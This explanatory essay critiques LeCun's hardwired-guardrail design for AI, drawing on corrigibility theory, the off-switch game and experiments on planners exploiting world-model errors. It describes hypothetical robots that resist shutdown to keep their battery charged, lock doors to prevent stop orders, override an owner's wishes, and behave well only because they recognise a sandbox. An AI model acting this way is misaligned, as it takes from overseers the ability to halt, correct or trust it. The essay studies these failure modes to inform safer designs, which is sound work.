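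One person can be enough to cause trouble. Suppose a man who is trying to stop drinking tells his household robot to fetch the whisky. Submission says to fetch it. Empathy probably says not to, although that depends on how far ahead the robot looks, since for the next hour the whisky may make him happier. Now suppose that the robot has decided to pour the bottle down the sink, and he tells it to stop. What it does in each case depends on how the designer ranked the guardrails:

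| Ranking | "Fetch the whisky" | "Stop pouring" |
|---|---|---|
| All orders above empathy | Fetches it | Stops |
| Empathy above all orders | Refuses | Keeps pouring |
| Orders to stop, then empathy, then other orders | Refuses | Stops |

If submission means following orders, LeCun's list, with submission first, produces the behavior in the top row. The middle row is close to the mother in Hinton's analogy, who takes the knife away. I think the bottom row is best, because the robot refuses to help with the harm but leaves the man in charge of his own house. The robot will behave this way only if the designer splits submission in two and ranks accepting a halt above carrying out a command.

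Even then, a robot that put empathy above every ordinary order might refuse to bring its user butter because it is bad for his health. The designer would have to decide how serious a harm must be before the robot may refuse, and reasonable people would disagree about that. Stopping can also cause harm, for instance if the robot is carrying him downstairs. And if he asks for a drink after telling the robot last week, while sober, never to bring him one, an objective to obey him doesn't settle which order it should follow.

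### What the formal results prove

*Want to Ensure AI Never Threatens Humanity?*, a sympathetic commentary on LeCun in The Algorithmic Bridge, says that making an AI good for people is easier than making it want to stay under control. The mathematical work suggests the opposite, because researchers can at least state what staying under control means.

The usual starting point is a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues on corrigibility, which is the property of letting people correct or shut down an AI without resistance. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates their five requirements. The machine must:

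- shut down when somebody presses the button
- not stop people from pressing it
- not try to get the button pressed
- make sure that any machine it builds will also shut down
- otherwise do its normal job

Soares and colleagues examined several ways of writing these requirements into an agent's goals and found none that met them all, but they did not prove that none exists. The requirements cover stopping but not obeying other commands, so a robot that refuses to fetch whisky can still satisfy them all.

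Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a reason for a machine to accept the button without a special drive. In their off-switch game, a robot has a plan whose value to a human, U, it does not know for certain. It can act, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide. If the human knows U and always chooses correctly, waiting is worth

E[max(U, 0)]

where E means the average over what the robot thinks U might be. This is never less than the value of acting, E[U], or of switching off, which is 0. Say the robot gives the plan a 70 percent chance of being worth 10 and a 30 percent chance of being worth −10. Acting is worth 4 on average. Waiting is worth 7, because the human will block the plan when it is bad.

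The proof assumes that the human chooses well. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability q, waiting is worth 7 − 10q, and once q passes 0.3 the robot does better by ignoring him. A robot that is already sure of U gains nothing by waiting, even if the human always chooses well. This deference depends on the robot's uncertainty about U and its confidence in the human's judgement, and a very capable machine might have little of either. Garber and colleagues, cited by Nayebi, showed in 2025 that giving the human more information can also make the robot less willing to wait.

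Smitha Milli and colleagues proved in 2017 that when a human is not perfectly rational, a robot that works out what he really prefers can always do better for him than one that follows his literal orders. That would favour refusing the whisky, but the result assumes that the robot has a good model of what the human cares about and how he makes mistakes. When the model is wrong, the advantage shrinks or disappears, and they suggest that robots should err on the side of obedience.

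Nayebi's approach comes closest to what LeCun needs. He gives the machine five separate scores, which are, in order of priority:

1. waiting for human approval before acting
2. keeping the off switch working
3. telling the truth
4. avoiding actions that close off future options
5. doing the task

He adds up the five scores using fixed weights that are much larger for safety than for the task. With invented weights of 20, 7, 6, 5 and 1, and a task score between −1 and 1, acting without approval moves the first score from +1 to −1, which takes 40 points off the total. The machine can gain at most 26 points from the other four scores combined, so acting without approval always leaves it with a lower total.

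This has the same form as LeCun's weighted sum, which helps his case. Nayebi also proves that no single reward function can meet all five corrigibility requirements in every world where the machine can rewire its own reward to yield more than any honest reward could. But Nayebi's own solution also adds up to a single number, and the simplest version of the game includes no rewiring move, so the proof doesn't by itself rule out LeCun's single cost. LeCun would still have to stop the configurator from changing the weights.

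The theorem is less surprising than the phrase "provably corrigible" suggests. Nayebi rewards the machine more for asking than for anything else, so it asks. His contribution is working out how large the reward has to be, and extending the result to many steps and to scores that the machine has learned imperfectly. The extension limits the chance of failure in proportion to the error in the scores, but only if that error is limited in every possible situation. Training normally gives a low average error, but the error can still be huge in one strange case, such as the heroin ward.

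The five scores don't include empathy. Nayebi proves that a machine can be corrigible without being good for people, and the reverse. To get both, he assumes that the human stops the machine whenever its plan is worse than doing nothing, and that shutting down does no harm on average. The man asking for whisky breaks the first assumption, since he is the only person in the house who won't stop the robot. The proofs also don't help with disagreement between people, because the game has only one human.

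### Is it like making laws?

LeCun's general answer is that people already do this for each other with laws. According to The Decoder, he suggested controlling AI in a similar way, by building "moral character" into it. Axios asked him in an older interview, quoted by Gizmodo, about a hedge fund's bot that makes money by buying up food and then destroying the rest of the world's supply. LeCun replied that society has checks and balances and "all sorts of rules and laws".

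The comparison is partly convincing, because courts apply the standard of "reasonable care" even though no legislature has defined it exactly. Law also offers an answer to whose orders count, since it already determines when a parent decides for a child or a guardian for an adult. *Learning societal values from law as part of an AGI* argues that law could reduce the risk of giving an AI the wrong objectives, but acknowledges that the legal system is far from perfect.

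But the legal standard of "reasonable care" works because a judge decides what it means in each case. LeCun's machine would have to turn it into a number before every action, so its cost module would need something like a judge. That would be another learned score, with the same problems as the one Byrnes described. Legislatures also amend laws that turn out badly. Taken literally, LeCun's ban on modifying the intrinsic cost would stop the owners from correcting a bad guardrail in a running machine, even though letting people correct the machine is a large part of the purpose of submission.

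Laws also apply to people who mostly have some empathy already and want to stay out of prison. *Alignment is social*, a 2025 conference abstract, describes getting self-interested humans to act for the good of others as the basic alignment challenge of human societies, and argues that societies don't meet it by adding up individual preferences. The expectation of arrest deters most traders from destroying the world's food supply. It would affect the bot's behavior only if the bot's objective included a penalty for breaking the law, and somebody would have to write that penalty too.

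## Would hardwired guardrails hold in a capable system?

Even good scores for empathy and submission, locked into the machine, would control its behaviour only indirectly. The machine carries out whichever plan has the best predicted total score, so a guardrail fails if the prediction is wrong, if the guardrail's score is wrong for the predicted outcome, or if other scores in the total outweigh it.

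### New situations

Byrnes sees two ways a frozen score could fail in out-of-distribution situations, meaning ones unlike those in its training. First, human raters trained the score on video of a robot flailing about near people, so its output for a very different scene is little better than a guess. Second, the critic, the module that predicts future values of the frozen score, learned from plans the machine has already tried or imagined. It may make a wrong prediction for a new kind of plan, even when the frozen score itself would be correct.

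In his example of the first problem, a robot discovers that films of happy people earn it a good score. It starts making its own films and finds that certain odd textures raise the score further. This does no harm until somebody wants to turn the film off, which would lower the robot's score. To illustrate the second problem, he describes a machine that can invent new technology. Many of its options resemble nothing in its memory, and when the critic wrongly gives one a good score, the machine sees it as a brilliant idea.

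A planner searches for plans with low scores, and a plan can score low because it is good or because the scorer is wrong, so the search finds such errors more often than chance would. Suppose that every available plan is equally bad and should score 10, but the scorer makes an independent, normally distributed error on each one, with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the lowest score among 10 plans will be about 8.5. Among 1,000 plans it will be about 6.8, and among a million about 5.1. These lower scores come entirely from the scorer's errors, since the plans are all equally bad.

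A more capable machine can search through more plans, so it is more likely to find ones that are scored wrongly unless the scoring improves too. The world model and the critic may well improve because they keep learning, which is a fair reply to half of Byrnes's worry. But the hardwired score cannot improve, because LeCun does not let it learn. Hardwiring stops the score from drifting, but it also preserves the score's original errors while the planner gets better at finding them.

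Another reply is to penalise any plan that leads the machine into unfamiliar situations. Byrnes thinks the idea is promising, but he expects the obvious versions to cripple the machine's ability to learn and do research.

### A fixed score and a changing description

LeCun's preferred world model is a JEPA, or joint-embedding predictive architecture. Its encoder turns an image into a list of numbers called a representation. The model then predicts the representation that will follow an action, without predicting every pixel. If a guardrail uses these numbers as input, it depends on them keeping the same meaning. Suppose one of them tracks how distressed a nearby face looks. After more training, the encoder might spread that information over many numbers and use the original one for something else. The guardrail would then stop responding to distress, even though its designers hadn't changed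 it.

A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested treating "immutable" as "learning very slowly". The designers would update the world model only between versions of the machine, and would check or retrain the guardrails each time. This would probably work, but LeCun wants machines that pick up new skills the way animals do, and in his paper the world model adjusts itself after the machine acts. A household robot that could learn nothing new about its household until the next release would be much less useful.

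Designers could instead freeze only the encoder and let the rest of the world model learn. The encoder's outputs would keep their meaning, but the guardrail could never respond to anything the encoder leaves out. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe state and an unsafe one can share a representation, so a safety filter has to treat them the same. An encoder trained mostly on moving objects might well preserve the position of a person's arm but lose their facial expression.

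### Acting without planning

LeCun calls the machine's faster, reactive mode Mode-1. In this mode, a policy module chooses an action directly from the perceived state of the world, and no guardrail checks the action first. He included it because planning is slow and the machine has only one world model, which can handle one complex task at a time. When a skill no longer needs planning, the world model is free for another task.

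To teach the policy module a skill, the machine first plans its actions with the guardrails in place, then adjusts the policy until its actions are close to the planned ones. The guardrails therefore influence Mode-1 only through the planned actions that the policy learns to copy. A robot that learned to chop onions in an empty kitchen, for example, may have learned a fast stroke without ever having to account for a child's hand. LeCun also allows the policy module to learn by imitating a human expert, in which case the guardrails may not shape the skill at all.

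LeCun criticises fine-tuned language models for much the same weakness, but it looks fixable in his own design. In his paper, the machine can already predict one step ahead during Mode-1, to check its world model against what happens. The guardrails could use the same prediction to block an action before the machine moves if the next state looks dangerous. One step is enough to detect a knife about to reach a hand, but not harm that develops more slowly.

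### Drives that compete with submission

LeCun's suggested drives also include hunger (for a robot, a low battery), pain and curiosity. Byrnes argues that all three work against human control because of instrumental convergence, the thesis behind Hinton's warning. A robot driven to avoid an empty battery has a reason to secure the charger and to stop anybody from unplugging it.

The strength of that reason depends on how far ahead the robot looks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hunger adds a penalty of 3 for every minute the robot expects to spend switched off, and that resisting the off switch carries a single penalty of 50. A robot that looks 10 minutes ahead compares 30 with 50 and lets itself be switched off. One that looks 100 minutes ahead compares 300 with 50 and resists. Both have the same drives, but the second is better at planning, so a test of the first would have been misleading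 about how the second behaves.

The designers could fix this example by adding a penalty of 5 for every minute the robot keeps running after it is ordered to stop. The robot would then submit no matter how far ahead it plans. A hard constraint would have the same effect. But a robot that locks the door before anyone can give the order hasn't disobeyed an order, so the rule would also have to cover preventing orders.

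Byrnes argues that removing hunger, pain and curiosity would not be enough. The machine may need curiosity to learn, and an ordinary goal, such as designing a better solar cell, also gives it a reason to stay switched on. He answers the objection that people feel hunger and curiosity and still make good assistants by saying that most people also have built-in kindness. A sociopath with the same appetites, he says, does not become kind just because others treat him well.

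LeCun includes curiosity in his design to give the world model a wider range of experience, which should improve the machine's predictions over time. But curiosity also rewards the machine for entering new situations, where a hardwired guardrail is most likely to be wrong.

### Correcting a bad guardrail

Designers might discover, after selling the robots, that the empathy score counts tears of joy as pain and makes the robots interrupt happy events. LeCun's ban on modifying the intrinsic cost, read literally, would prevent the designers from fixing the error.

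A more sensible reading is that the machine may never change its own guardrails, but its makers can replace them between versions. The machine then has to accept the replacement. Correcting the empathy guardrail would let weddings go ahead, which the faulty score counts as a great deal of pain, so the guardrail gives the machine a reason to reject the correction. Submission has to outweigh that reason, which is another argument for ranking accepting a halt above empathy.

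A module that does not learn is also not necessarily tamper-proof. A machine that can rewrite its own software might be able to change the guardrails even though LeCun's training rules leave them fixed. It might not even need to, since it could avoid observing whatever would produce a bad score. For example, a robot that never enters the room where somebody is suffering may have no evidence of the suffering.

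### What the existing planners optimise

Researchers have built several planners around JEPA world models, and the planning objectives they describe consist of a task objective. The robot planner in *V-JEPA 2* (2025) looks for actions that minimise the distance between the predicted representation and that of a goal image. *UniJEPA* (2026) adds up the squared distance at every step:

cost = Σ ‖ẑ[h] − z_goal‖², for h from 1 to H

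Here ẑ[h] is the representation predicted after h steps, z_goal is the goal's representation, and H is the length of the plan. The expression has no term for safety. *VJEPA* (2026), in a short review, describes other JEPA planners as minimising a cost based on the goal. LeWorldModel, which LeCun co-wrote in 2026, also plans toward a goal image, and its training includes no direct safety supervision, according to *JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026).

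This doesn't count heavily against LeCun's design, because most of these planners push blocks around or find their way through simulated rooms, where there is nobody to protect. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) describes the performance of earlier planners as "promising yet still limited". LeCun's company, AMI Labs, may also have unpublished work. Begeek's *World models* (2026) reports that world-model startups, among which it counts AMI Labs, say so little about their products that even partners and suppliers sometimes do not know what they are making. Still, the part of LeCun's design meant to make it safe has been tested much less than the part that gets tasks done.

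### More search can give worse plans

These planners do provide evidence about whether search exploits errors in the world model. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025), which LeCun co-authored, studied planners that improve a plan by gradient descent on a cost function, the method LeCun favours in his proposal. On a maze task, the predicted distance to the goal shrank as the planner worked, but the true distance did not. The planner was finding action sequences that succeeded only inside the world model. Training the model on deliberately perturbed examples improved the planner enough to match or outperform a sampling method in a tenth of the time.

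Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, found that the sampling method, which tries many plans and keeps the best, is often vulnerable to the problem too, although it had seemed fairly safe. Their planner tried 300 action sequences in each round, kept the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, and sampled new ones around those. They carried out its plan after every round to see whether it worked. On a task that involved going through a door between two rooms, 56 percent of the plans succeeded after 11 rounds, 39 percent after 30 and 28 percent after 60. The predicted cost kept falling, and some of the final plans left the agent on the wrong side of the wall.

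Across 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, seven ended up failing 14 to 68 percent of the problems they had already solved. The other six failed at most 8 percent. One of those six used a maze task of the kind Agrawal and colleagues had used to compare the two methods, which may be why sampling looked so robust to them.

The world model's predictions were almost no help in identifying which plans would fail. On the door task, the predicted cost separated failed plans from successful ones no better than chance. Tian and colleagues got much better results with a small second network that infers which actions would have produced the predicted states. Penalising plans whose actions did not match the inferred ones raised success after 30 rounds from 39 to 76 percent.

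The planners in these experiments had no guardrails, so the errors they exploited were all about the task. But LeCun's machine would minimise the task and guardrail terms in one sum, using the same world model, so there is no obvious reason why errors in the guardrail would be safe from this. His machine would also replan after every action or two, which catches some mistakes before they grow. This would help a robot that is drifting toward the wrong room, but not if the first action is harmful.

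### Safety terms and safety filters

Kim and colleagues came close to testing LeCun's guardrails directly. They used JEPA world models to park simulated vehicles in 288 trials, 96 each with a car, a lorry with a trailer, and a car in a photorealistic car park. One version had a second network that predicted the distance to the nearest obstacle, and added a large penalty to any plan predicted to hit something. Another used a shield, which rejected a plan unless it stayed safe across a margin of error and left room for an emergency stop. The researchers based the margin on the prediction errors from 1,000 other drives.

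| Method | Measure | Car | Lorry and trailer | Photorealistic car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Unsafe trials | 36.5% | 41.7% | 12.5% |
| Penalty | Parked successfully | 29.2% | 35.4% | 57.3% |
| Shield | Unsafe trials | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Shield | Parked successfully | 84.4% | 82.3% | 99.0% |

The two systems also differed in other ways, so the shield does not explain the whole gap. But when the researchers removed the shield from their own system, 34.4 percent of the lorry trials became unsafe. When they kept the shield but removed its margin for error, some trials in the first two settings became unsafe again. These results favour guardrails that work as constraints and allow for prediction errors over a simple penalty term.

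Despite the zeros, the guarantee behind the shield holds only with 95 percent probability, for situations of the same kind as the 1,000 drives, and it assumes that obstacles stay still. A toddler moving through a car park would break that assumption. Kim and colleagues could also measure clearance in metres, but nobody has a comparable way to measure joy.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) deals with unfamiliar situations. It describes a simulated car whose world model was trained without any examples of the car entering a certain danger zone. When the model simulated the car driving in, it predicted that the car would jump to somewhere safe. A guardrail that relied on this prediction would have let the car enter the danger zone.

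To address this, they trained several predictors and treated strong disagreement among them as a danger. They tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The arm's policy, trained with a mild penalty for failure, failed in 41 percent of 1,000 trials without a filter. An ordinary safety filter, which overrides actions predicted to end badly, cut failures to 30 percent, and a version that also avoided strong disagreement among the predictors cut them to 20 percent. This is encouraging for Mode-1, which, like the arm's policy, acts without planning.

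The new filter was safer but interfered more with the robot. It overrode the robot's actions 38 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for the ordinary filter, and left 8 percent of the trials unfinished instead of 1 percent. A different measure of uncertainty reduced failures to 18 percent but left 28 percent of the trials unfinished. Byrnes's fear that a machine penalised for novelty could do little seems reasonable given these numbers, though the new filter preserved most of the robot's usefulness. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that their predictors can agree and still be wrong.

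A filter could instead adjust to its own prediction errors. The one in *When World Models Lie* (2026) compares each prediction with what the robot then observes, and becomes more cautious as the errors grow. This suits a world that changes gradually, but the filter can adjust only after an error, and the first one might be serious. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that methods based on average predicted cost are vulnerable to rare events and badly specified costs. An empathy score is likely to have both problems.

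Training good behaviour into a language model, the alternative to LeCun's proposal, also has a mixed record. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) found that training older versions of Anthropic's Claude to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the models' own misbehaviour to about zero on a rather different test. Training on cases similar to the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. But Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

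### Trial and error in a sandbox

LeCun does not claim to have solved all this in advance. On a slide from his Harvard talk, he proposes to work out alignment by trial and error, with the systems confined to sandboxes during testing. On another, he lists planning with inaccurate world models and preventing bad plans where the model is uncertain among the problems to solve. He had therefore identified the weakness that Tian and colleagues later measured.

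Testing is good at finding failures of that kind. Tian and colleagues suggest that about 50 problems are enough for a first check on whether a planner is exploiting its world model. The usual benchmarks can miss this exploitation because they let the planner keep correcting itself. A sandbox could also show that a robot resists its off switch, or that its empathy score gives the wrong result at a wedding, before anybody gets hurt. The designers would then have to be free to change the score.

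Passing tests is only weak evidence that a failure will never happen. After 288 trials without an accident, the true accident rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, by the usual statistical rule of dividing three by the number of trials. At that rate, a robot that did a hundred such jobs a day would average about one accident a day. More accident-free trials would lower the estimate, but it would still apply only to conditions like those in the test, not to situations the testers never thought of or to the longer plans a later version might make. A capable machine might also recognise the sandbox and predict that misbehaving there would get it modified, in which case its good behaviour would be weak evidence of what it would do outside.

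The sandbox also has to be secure. LeCun told Forlini that the recent incidents with AI agents were "totally preventable" and that many AI labs lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity. If he is right, his method for solving alignment depends on something many AI labs do badly. Better engineering would help, but a more capable planner would also be better at finding any remaining leaks.
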